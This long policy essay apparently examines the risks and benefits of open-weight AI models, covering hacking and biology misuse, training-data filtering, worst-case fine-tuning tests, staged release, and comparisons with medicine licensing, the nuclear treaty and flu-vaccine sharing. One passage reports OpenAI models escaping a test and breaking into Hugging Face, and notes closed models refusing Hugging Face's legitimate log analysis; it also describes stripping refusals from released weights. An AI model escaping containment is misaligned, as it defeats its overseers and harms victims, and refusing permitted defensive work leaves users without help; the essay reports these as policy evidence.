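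Defenders use open models too, and any estimate of marginal risk has to subtract what they gain. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions, but the closed models it tried refused because the material looked like an attack. It instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and, Uren reports, finished in hours work that would normally take days. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

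### Biological weapons

In biology, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models now do better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. It put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If biology follows the same pattern, these skills would reach open models within a year, although AISI warns against using its cyber results to judge other skills.

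CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered them more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, so some of the answers may have been wrong. Even with correct answers, somebody would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work to make a weapon.

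In 2025 the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND studied different kinds of AI and reached different conclusions about how urgent the danger was. According to *Beyond the Binary*, published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, both agreed that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise. That agreement is now more than a year old. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, still discusses such an attack as a future event, but notes that developers and government institutes treat it as a credible concern.

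A lack of incidents is weaker evidence of safety for biology than for hacking. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar epidemic by one in ten thousand. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the release would most likely cause no such epidemic for centuries. Policymakers therefore can't judge whether a release was safe by waiting for incidents, and have to rely on tests and expert judgement, which are also uncertain.

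### Removing dangerous material from the training data

One response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological threats and training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They then attacked the models by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed.

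The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after training, and filtering did not hurt performance on unrelated tasks. This is probably the best result so far for any safeguard meant to survive publication of the weights. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals, whereas an attacker with a filtered model has to find the missing knowledge and train the model on it.

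The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against people who wouldn't know what to look for. The models were small, less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and a larger model might fill in more of the gaps by reasoning. It is also too late to filter a model that is already public.

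Hacking skill is harder to filter out. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing the program, so a developer that removed that knowledge would lose the coding ability that customers want. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and reports that cyber skill grew "faster than we expected" as it expanded the later stages of training. Axios reports that the company also had the model practise hacking in controlled environments. Skipping that practice might have reduced the risk somewhat, but Z.ai presented the new skill as a benefit to defenders.

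Developers can also try to erase knowledge from a model after training, called unlearning, or build models that resist tampering. Özcan and colleagues consider these methods promising but immature, because it isn't clear whether they work on large models or whether an attacker could restore the knowledge.

### Testing a model at its worst

A developer can test how dangerous its model could become in someone else's hands. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on contests in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

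Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and then published the weights.

This is a much better test than asking an unaltered model dangerous questions, since attackers will alter the model. But its results are reliable only if OpenAI tried about as hard as a capable attacker would, and attackers have years to try while the company had weeks or months. As better training methods and tools appear, people can also apply them to the old weights.

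The other problem is that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against existing models. An opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, notes that the company found it not "substantially" more dangerous than those models and calls this standard a moving target, which is the same problem as the ten releases that each add 5%. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable tests, and other people had published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards. OpenAI learned something useful about its own model from the tests, but they did little to limit what attackers could download.

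Government testers could apply a common standard, but their assessments often come late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release. CAISI and AISI reported on K3 four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights, and called their results preliminary. Neither institute could have stopped a Chinese company from releasing its weights.

### Publishing only the smaller models

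Some developers publish small models and keep their largest ones closed. Google, for example, publishes Gemma and keeps Gemini closed. Poorer countries keep much of the benefit, since small models like the one on the Zanzibar tablets are the ones they can afford to run.

Small models, however, grow more capable over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a home computer's graphics processor performed as well as the best models had a year or less before. Publishing only small models therefore mostly delays the spread of a given skill, by about a year on that estimate.

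Size is also a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, just over a quarter as many as K3, but scores 54% on ExploitBench, compared with 32% for K3. GLM-5.2 has the same base model as GLM-5.3 but scored less than half as high. A rule that restricted only the very largest models would have stopped K3 but not GLM-5.3, despite its higher score. The main attraction of such a rule is that it is easy to check, but regulators would have to combine it with tests of what a model can do.

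### Waiting until defenders have prepared

A firm can also hold its weights back while defenders use the model to find and fix flaws. Suppose it could publish today but waits T months, and a rival publishes an equal model after S months. Once the rival has published, attackers have the capability whatever the first firm does. The delay it gains is the smaller of the two numbers:

delay gained = min(T, S)

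If the firm waits twelve months and the rival takes five, defenders get five months. The firm's last seven months of waiting add nothing to safety, and it loses users to its rival. If the firm waits only two months, defenders get two months instead of the five they could have had. Even if the firm never publishes, defenders gain only S months, the time the rival takes. With several rivals, S is the time the fastest one takes.

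Nobody knows S in advance. Suppose it is equally likely to be two months or ten, an average of six. A firm that waits six months gains two months in the first case and six in the second, or four on average. If the rival were certain to take six months, the same wait would gain six. Plans that treat the average gap between open and closed models as a guaranteed head start therefore overestimate the time gained by waiting.

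Mythos Preview is a real example, although Anthropic never planned to publish its weights. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to vetted defenders. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks, so S was a little under five months. In the meantime, according to Fasano and colleagues, defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The two models are roughly comparable. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench and Z.ai reports 54% for GLM-5.3, though the set-ups differed.

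That is a substantial result for five months, but somebody still has to repair each flaw, and users have to install the repair. Published repairs can also help attackers find the flaws, as the Firefox experiment showed. An organisation that updates within days gains from the head start, while one that takes a year may end up worse off, with thousands of newly published flaws in its systems and a free model that attackers can use to exploit some of them.

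Z.ai's own delay was much shorter. It gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments for two weeks before the public release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. With T at half a month, defenders gained at most that much time. If no other company was about to publish an equal model, Z.ai could have given them more time by waiting longer. But it would also have lost more time in the market, and it would have borne that loss alone while the whole world shared the benefit.

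### Proposals for tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* combines several of these measures. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers and governments decide how openly to release a model based on how safe they can show it to be. Most models would stay open to everyone. Government safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods. If a model exceeded a threshold but was still valuable to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as medical researchers apply for data from the UK Biobank. Others could run experiments on the model in a controlled environment, or sandbox, without obtaining the weights.

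They also want governments to prepare for misuse that gets through, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and setting up teams to track AI-assisted attacks. These measures would be useful whatever happens to the rest of the proposal, because they don't depend on any developer's cooperation.

The most serious objection to the tiers is that they depend on cooperation. A threshold in Europe or America does little if a company elsewhere publishes an equally capable model, because min(T, S) then applies again. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to makers of biological and other weapons and kept it closed behind extra safeguards. DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions, and it outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so this doesn't prove that R1 was as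 dangerous, but nobody had a common test to settle whether it was.

Supporters can reply that common standards have to start somewhere. Z.ai's two-week hold, a year after OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, suggests that at least one Chinese company sees a reason to give defenders a head start. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models already asks developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, because monitoring afterwards is difficult.

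Limited downloads can also leak. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights were soon on public file-sharing sites. One dishonest or careless recipient is enough to cause a leak, so each additional recipient adds to the risk. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but whoever runs the sandbox can shut people out, which removes much of the reason for wanting the weights.

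The credentials may be the greatest difficulty for developing countries. A university with a security office can meet the conditions for sensitive medical data, but Jacaranda Health and Sunbird might struggle to, and groups like these have done the most with open weights. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. They think this might still be the safest course, especially if many governments agreed to it. Governments whose citizens would lose access have good reason to ask who sets the threshold.

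The effect of such a tier depends on where that threshold lies. A tier that covered only models with exceptional skill in hacking or biology would hardly affect translation or routine health advice, but it could leave a national bank's security team without a good enough model. Even Hugging Face, a well-known American company, had that problem when the closed models refused its requests.

### Who bears the harm

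Even if Malawi's government banned open models, criminals abroad could still use them against Malawian hospitals. Neither the developer nor the people who benefit from the model pay for the damage.

Small institutions are probably the most exposed. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Technicians often have to test a fix before installing it, in case it crashes something, and may have to take the system offline. A large bank has staff for this, but a district hospital may have one technician or none, and can't easily switch off its patient records for an afternoon. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. K3's success in the simulated network, which had weak protection and no defenders,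 is therefore more relevant to the hospital than to the bank.

A five-month head start helps a hospital only if someone finds the flaw, repairs it and gets the repair installed in that time. If the hospital updates its computers once a year, most of the benefit goes to other people. Outside help may also be scarce when it is most needed. Lambert cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency cyber teams were strained in October, and busy teams are likely to serve customers who can pay.

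The damage can be severe even in richer countries. Uren describes how a hacker wiped Romania's entire land registry and its backups in July 2026, after failing to extort money from the agency. A week later, the property market was still at a standstill and people couldn't prove that they owned their homes. The hacker got in with a valid login, and there is no sign that AI was involved. A poorer country with fewer backups and technicians could take much longer to recover.

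Keeping weights closed would protect such places only until a rival released its own, and would also take away a tool they could use. Money for backups, updates and trained staff would help against every kind of attacker, and Özcan and colleagues argue that public infrastructure should get security tools at prices it can afford. Those tools could include open models. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3 fits on six H200 processors, so a standard server with eight could run it. A national response team might share one such server among many hospitals, though the team would still need people to visit the hospitals and install the fixes.

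## How far medicines and model weights are comparable

People compare AI models with medicines because both are expensive to create and cheap to copy. But arrangements for access to medicines also depended on other things, such as who could manufacture a copy and what happened when cheap pills ended up in a rich country. Some differences between AI models and medicines make it easier to get AI to poorer countries, but another makes it much more dangerous to lose control of a copy.

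### Cost of creation

Direct spending on a successful drug is only about a fifth of the full cost of developing it. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* covers 38 drugs that the American regulator approved in 2019 and puts the median direct cost at $150 million. Including failed drugs and the cost of tying up money for years raises the median to $708 million. The mean is higher, at $1.31 billion, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, made the same two adjustments for an earlier period, which raised the mean from $173 million to $879 million.

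AI companies also spend most of their research money finding out what works. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models it did not release.

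A firm that comes later can skip some of this. A generic manufacturer already knows that the drug works. An AI company can read published research, or train its model on the outputs of a better one (distillation). Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in about a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu are cautious about concluding from these figures that the companies skipped experiments. A company that did so should spend a larger share of its budget on final training, and MiniMax did (23%), but Z.ai's share (12%) was close to OpenAI's.

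A company trying to catch up with a market leader is also in a better legal position in AI than in medicines. A drug patent binds even a firm that discovers the drug independently, but no similar right stops Z.ai from training its own model until it is as good as Claude. Governments needed compulsory licences because otherwise only the patent owner could legally supply the drug. In AI, a rival can supply a substitute without the leader's permission, which is how Chinese companies came to offer so many.

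Staying at the front is getting more expensive, however. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape* reports that the 16 largest drug companies spent $159.1 billion on research in all of 2025, or about $10 billion each. Anthropic's figure presumably includes running its models for customers, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, a developing country that relies on followers needs someone to keep paying for the leading models they follow.

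### Factories, computers and secrets

Anyone can copy a file of weights for the price of the storage and the download. Copying a medicine takes a factory and sometimes know-how, the unpatented and often secret knowledge of how to make a product work, which can take years to pass on. The Medicines Patent Pool (2025), which negotiates licences to make drugs for poorer countries, has run a programme with the World Health Organization (WHO) since 2021 to teach manufacturers to make mRNA vaccines. The programme's second phase will last until 2030 and aims for self-sustaining production in at least ten low- and middle-income countries.

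Weights already contain the results of the developer's know-how, so Sunbird didn't need Alibaba's engineers to come to Kampala and show it how to run Qwen.

However, every answer from a model takes computing power, while a patient needs no equipment to take a pill. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a large AI data centre that draws a gigawatt of power at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Few countries need one that big, and a ministry that buys computers to run Kimi can use them for whatever model replaces it.

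The owner of a drug patent can sue anyone who makes the drug where the patent is in force, but AI developers may have no similar claim against a stranger who obtains their model weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't cover weights, because it requires a human author and no human chooses the individual numbers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) agrees, but notes that no court has settled the question.

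A developer can still rely on contracts with the people it gave the weights to, and on trade secret law, which protects information only while it stays secret. Neither helps much once thousands of other people have copies of the weights.

### Stopping supply

Drugs get used up, so if a company stops shipping HIV pills to a country, the health ministry has only as long as its stockpile lasts to find another supplier. A trader who has been reselling the pills abroad also runs out. The company can therefore limit resale by halting the next shipment, and the ministry can give itself time to respond to a cutoff by keeping six months' supply in a warehouse.

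AI offers less of a middle ground than medicines do. Users cannot stockpile hosted access, so they lose it as soon as the provider cuts it off, but nobody can stop them from using weights they have already downloaded.

### When a copy escapes

Drug companies worry about diversion, in which a product meant for some users reaches others who were excluded or charged more. For example, traders have resold cheap HIV drugs in Europe that were meant for Africa. The company loses a full-price sale, and a patient in Africa may go without. But each diverted pill still treats one person, and the harm grows in proportion to the number of pills. If 2% of a shipment is diverted, the other 98% can still reach the intended patients.

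Medicines can hurt people other than the patient, as when careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. But a stolen crate of antibiotics contains a fixed number of doses, whereas one leaked model can be copied for everyone who wants it.

The risk of leaks matters for any plan to share model weights with a limited group. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies build a frontier model together. Users in the member countries could reach it through a central service, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each country, which could adapt it and sell access locally. The second option gives each country more independence but creates more places from which the weights can leak.

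Suppose there are 50 licensees, each with a 2% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, and that the chances are independent. Each one has a 98% chance of getting through the year without a leak. The chance that all 50 do is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. So:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Over two years the chance rises to 87%. If one of a drug company's 50 equally large distributors diverted everything it received, the company would lose 2% of its supply, whereas an AI developer in the same position would lose control of the model.

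| Licensees | 2% chance each | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 10% |

Reducing the yearly risk for 50 licensees to 5% requires each one to be about twenty times as secure as in the example, which would be hard for a university or a small ministry. Cutting the number of licensees to ten also lowers the risk, but it leaves most countries without access.

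The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has good data on how often licensees leak. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If all 50 used the same security software, one flaw could expose many of them at once. Leaks would then cluster in fewer years, and the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be below 64%. But a determined thief can look for the weakest licensee, so good average security is not very reassuring.

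A leak, like a deliberate release, does less harm if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. Limited sharing is therefore riskiest when a model is far ahead of its rivals, which is also when poorer countries would gain most from being included.

### The nuclear bargain

Because a leaked model can hurt people who never used it, some researchers prefer to compare AI with technologies that are dangerous as well as useful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares it with nuclear energy and cites an earlier study by Klein and Patrick that examined the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for governing AI.

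Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. Article IV recognises every member's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge where they can. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody is diverting material to bombs.

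The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. About 190 countries have joined it, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Its main failure is North Korea, which joined in 1985, gained knowledge as a member that no one could take back, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Many of the countries without nuclear weapons think the nuclear powers have not kept their commitments under the treaty, mostly on disarmament rather than on access to peaceful technology. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers worked together at the treaty's review conference in May 2026 to remove specific commitments on reducing their arsenals from the draft agreement. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, South Africa and two richer countries afterwards complained that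 the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility. The conference ended without agreement, as the previous two had.

The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran objected, and also wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Many other members wanted to express concern that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Members still generally supported the treaty, including its provisions on peaceful use.

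This bargain is easier to enforce against countries without nuclear weapons than against nuclear powers. A country that fails its inspections can lose access to nuclear fuel, while a nuclear power that doesn't disarm loses very little. Developing countries would have reason to expect the same imbalance in an AI treaty in which they accepted inspections now and the leading countries promised to share benefits later.

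Nuclear material is also much easier to track than weights. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and suppliers can stop delivering the new fuel that a reactor needs every year or two. A model fits on a portable drive and never needs refuelling, though the computers that run it are easier to count. AI also develops much faster than diplomats negotiate, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. The last nuclear review conference was in 2026 and the next is in 2031. ChatGPT came out less than five years before the 2026 conference.

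### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A country that depends on foreign nuclear fuel has a good reason to build its own enrichment plant, but the same plant can also make material for bombs. A guaranteed source of fuel weakens the case for building one. The IAEA therefore runs a fuel bank in the Kazakh city of Oskemen, which opened in October 2019 and holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for three years.

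A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its fuel supply and it can't get fuel any other way. The country must also have a full safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any problem with the country's compliance. The bank is also not supposed to distort the commercial market.

The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that no country has yet asked for fuel, according to the plant that stores it. Like insurance, the bank can be worth having even if nobody uses it, but no poorer country has tested whether it would deliver during a political dispute. The bank can also help only countries with nuclear power stations, which leaves out most of the poorest.

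An AI equivalent of a uranium reserve might be a copy of a good model, held by an international body with enough computers to serve a country that had lost its supplier. A hospital system could then switch to the reserve instead of shutting down. Developers would have to keep supplying new versions, because a model's value falls within months, whereas uranium keeps for decades. The body would also be one more place the weights could leak from.

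### Virus samples for vaccines

Influenza vaccines led to a different kind of bargain, in which developing countries had something that rich countries needed. For decades, countries sent samples of new flu viruses to laboratories working with the WHO, and companies used the samples to make vaccines. For most of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the dangerous H5N1 bird flu. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* describes how Indonesia demanded better access to vaccines made from its samples, and how other developing countries supported it.

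The negotiations that followed were slow. Developing countries wanted binding obligations to share vaccines, and rich countries wanted to avoid them. The H1N1 flu pandemic began in 2009, before they had agreed. According to *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines*, affected countries shared their samples without any promise of vaccines in return, which weakened the developing countries' position.

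WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under the Framework, a vaccine maker that wants virus samples has to sign a contract with the WHO. Typically, the company agrees either to give the WHO at least 10% of its vaccine output during a pandemic or to reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices, as *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* explains. The WHO receives its share as the vaccines come off the production line, so it doesn't have to wait for richer buyers to get theirs first.

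Rawlings, Kim and Huvos (2026), in *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*, report that 17 vaccine makers, with an estimated 87% of future production, have signed contracts that cover about 11% of the world's expected output. In the best case, that is 940 million doses in the first year, or roughly one for every nine people. Rawlings, Kim and Huvos work for the WHO, which runs the framework.

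There has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so nobody has received any of these doses. But companies have paid more than $350 million into the framework, and the money has gone towards flu preparations in 86 countries. Of 48 countries that got help with their drug regulators, 47 went on to license at least one COVID-19 vaccine. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, companies have also committed 250,000 diagnostic kits and up to five million courses of antiviral drugs.

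Contracts like those for flu did not exist for COVID-19, and a year after vaccines became available, only 4% of people in low-income countries were fully vaccinated. The flu contracts might not prevent the same outcome in an emergency, since a government could ban exports and stop a company from delivering what it had promised. Rawlings and colleagues acknowledge that this would seriously undermine the framework.

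It is too early to say whether the main promise will hold, but developing countries clearly support the principle. They want similar binding contracts in the WHO's new Pandemic Agreement, which covers other diseases. At the World Health Assembly in May 2026, Nigeria asked for benefits that were "legally binding and enforceable", and Burkina Faso said COVID-19 had exposed the limits of voluntary commitments. In *WHA79*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) blame the lack of a deal partly on rich countries' reluctance to accept binding contracts at the point of access. Some scholars doubt that the WHO has enough bargaining power to get developing countries a fair deal under the original contracts, according to *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*.

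WHO members now hope to finish the Pandemic Agreement's rules on sharing samples by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries can't sign the agreement until those rules are finished, according to PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas. One of the hardest questions is how to handle genetic sequences. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union, which differ on where to keep the data and when the duty to share benefits should begin.

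A genetic sequence is a file, so developing countries, like AI companies, have found it hard to attach conditions to information that people can get elsewhere. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that access to samples and data therefore gives countries unreliable leverage, and that tracking who used them may be impractical. He proposes that governments demand a share of vaccines when a company applies for permission to sell them.

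Love's suggestion might work for AI too, at least for countries with large markets. India or Brazil could require a foreign AI company to guarantee continued service as a condition of selling to its citizens. Malawi has less to bargain with, and a company could choose not to sell there. Developing countries could also offer data in languages that models handle badly, or promise not to build dangerous models. But they are short of data, and few of them could build a frontier model, so neither offer is likely to be worth as much as Indonesia's virus samples were in 2007.

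### Five tests for an access arrangement

These bargains and the medicines arrangements in the following sections had different aims, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. How many people does it reach? The number should count people who actually get the drug or use the model, since countries can be eligible for years without receiving anything.
2. How much leaks? For a drug, this is the share of supply that goes to the wrong users. For weights, it is the chance that even one copy escapes before rivals publish something as good. For hosted access, it is how much use excluded people manage to get, including by distillation.
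3. How reliable is supply? An arrangement has to keep working when the supplier's government wants the product for its own citizens, or falls out with the buyer's.
4. Can someone withdraw access after misuse? Ideally they could stop one user without cutting off a whole country.
5. Who decides? Somebody sets the conditions and judges whether a user has broken them, and a country that loses access may or may not be able to appeal.

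A provider that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a hospital, so the power to withdraw access makes that access less reliable. Whether a government should accept this power depends largely on who holds it and on whether the government has another supplier if it loses access.

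## Compulsory licensing: the law, its record and its reach to trade secrets

A government that cannot afford a patented drug can grant a compulsory licence to a generic maker or a state agency. Baker cites a study that found laws allowing this in 176 of 187 countries. Far fewer countries have used these laws, partly because some that did faced reprisals, and partly because a licence is of little use to a country with no factory to make the drug. Compulsory licensing is harder to apply to closed AI models because a licence only grants permission, and the makers of these models don't rely on patents to prevent copying.

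### The conditions in Article 31

Governments can choose their own reasons for licensing a drug, because Article 31 of the WTO's TRIPS agreement doesn't list any. Colombia's law, for example, allows licences for drugs with excessive prices, and Thailand's allows them for any public service. Article 31 does set conditions for how a government grants a licence and what the licensee may do with it.

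The government has to judge each request on its merits. The company that wants the licence must normally have offered the patent owner reasonable commercial terms and failed to get an agreement within a reasonable time. Governments can waive this requirement in a national emergency, in other cases of extreme urgency, or for "public non-commercial use", such as supplying state hospitals, but they still have to inform the owner. A country that is buying for its public health service therefore doesn't need to declare an emergency, although drug companies complained that Thailand had licensed their drugs without declaring one.

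If several patents cover a drug, an ordinary licence has to deal with each of them, but a government buying the drug for its own use can go ahead without searching for them all.

A compulsory licence covers only the purpose for which the government granted it. The patent owner can keep selling the product, and the government can license more competitors. The government may end the licence once the circumstances that led to it have ended and seem unlikely to recur, but it has to protect the licensee's legitimate interests. Without that protection, a generic maker would have little reason to build a production line that might become illegal to run a year later.

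The patent owner must receive "adequate remuneration", which depends on the economic value of the licence. The payment is often a small percentage of the generic's price. Thailand set it between 0.5% and 2% of sales. The owner can ask a court or another higher authority to review both the payment and the licence.

Finally, Article 31(f) requires licensees to supply mainly the domestic market. At first the only exception was for licences that remedied anti-competitive conduct.

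### Countries without factories

The domestic-supply rule caused few problems for Brazil or India, which had drug industries. Rwanda could grant a licence but had nobody to make the drug. A Canadian factory supplying Rwanda would need a Canadian licence for any patents there and would have to sell most of its output in Canada. To export 15.6 million tablets, the size of the order Rwanda eventually placed, the factory would have had to sell more than 15.6 million in Canada, in competition with the patent owner. Rwanda could still buy from a country where nobody had patented the drug, but after 2005 India was no longer such a country for new drugs.

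WTO members discussed the problem at Doha in November 2001, when the politics favoured poorer countries. A group of 39 drug companies and trade associations had just failed in a four-year lawsuit against South Africa over a law that allowed cheaper imports. After the anthrax attacks that autumn, the US government had threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Weber and Mills (2010) argue in *A one-time-only combination* that the threat made it harder for the United States to demand concessions from countries with HIV epidemics.

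The Doha Declaration confirmed that each country may choose its grounds for a licence and decide for itself what counts as an emergency. It left the factory problem for later talks. In August 2003 members agreed to waive the domestic-supply rule for drugs exported to countries that couldn't make them, and in 2017 the waiver became a permanent part of TRIPS as Article 31bis. Igbokwe and Tosato, in *Access to Medicines and Pharmaceutical Patents*, describe the procedure:

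1. The importing country notifies the WTO of the drug and the quantity it expects to need. Unless it is a least developed country, it also certifies that it can't make enough of the drug itself. If it has a patent on the drug, it has to license that too.
2. The exporting country grants a licence for no more than the notified quantity, and the manufacturer has to send all of it to the importing country.
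3. The manufacturer gives the product distinctive labels and packaging, or an unusual colour or shape, and posts the quantities and markings on a website before shipping.
4. The patent owner receives payment in the exporting country, based on what the drug is worth to the importing one.

Much of this procedure exists to prevent diversion. A customs officer in Europe, for example, could recognise a tablet meant for Africa by its colour. But it also ties each licence to one country and one quantity, so a manufacturer can't easily combine several small orders into one large enough to be worth filling.

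Thirty-seven developed countries chose never to import drugs this way, or to do so only in cases of extreme urgency. Several of them later had trouble getting enough COVID-19 vaccine.

### Rwanda's order from Canada

Rwanda is the only country that has received drugs through this procedure. Canada passed an export law in May 2004, and that December its largest generic maker, Apotex, agreed to produce a tablet that combined three HIV drugs. The Canadian law added several conditions of its own. A company could export only drugs on an official list, and the cabinet didn't add the tablet until September 2005. The tablet also had to pass Canada's safety review, which took about six months.

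By mid-2006 Apotex had an approved drug but no customer. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) asked several developing countries to apply, but pressure from drug companies and the World Bank made them unwilling to identify themselves. The Clinton Foundation eventually put Apotex in touch with Rwanda. *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda* (Hestermeyer, 2007) reports that in July 2007 Rwanda told the WTO it planned to import the tablets and would not enforce any patents on them.

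Apotex also had to ask the patent owners for voluntary licences. Canadian law required this even in an emergency, although TRIPS doesn't. The talks failed, and the government granted the compulsory licence on 19 September. The licence, the Canadian Intellectual Property Office's *CAMR Authorization* (2007), covers nine patents and allows 15.6 million tablets over two years. That was enough to treat 21,000 people for a year, according to The Pharma Letter's *Canada issues WTO compulsory license for HIV/AIDS drug*.

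Apotex still hadn't sold anything. Rwanda held a public tender open to other suppliers, and Apotex announced only in May 2008 that it had won. It shipped 6,785,000 tablets in September 2008 and another 7,628,000 in September 2009, the month the licence expired.

Apotex first quoted 41 cents a tablet, compared with $20 for the branded equivalent in the United States. It cut the price to about 20 cents, or roughly $140 per patient per year, to compete with Indian manufacturers. Two of the patent owners, GlaxoSmithKline and Shire, waived their royalties. The order was worth less than $3 million, and Apotex charged only for the ingredients. The company called the process "absolutely excruciating and painful".

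The Canadian government thought the process had gone well. In an October 2010 statement to the WTO, reproduced by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, it said the licensing procedure took just over two months out of three and a half years, and attributed the rest to finding a customer, the tender and manufacturing. The two-month figure is accurate, but it starts from Apotex's formal letters to the patent owners. It excludes the nine months Apotex waited for the cabinet to list the drug and about six months of informal talks with the owners.

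It isn't clear how much Rwanda gained from the licence. Cronin, a journalist who covered it in 2007, reported that MSF said the country was already importing generic versions.

*TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* (Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues, 2026) lists four other instances of the export procedure up to 2024, all of which failed. Two were the Canadian and Bolivian sides of one request. In 2021 Bolivia asked for 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, and a Canadian company, Biolyse, offered to make them. The vaccine wasn't on Canada's list of eligible products, and the government never added it. In 2008 Nepal had tried to buy a cancer drug from the Indian company Natco, but Natco withdrew its application after the patent owner sued.

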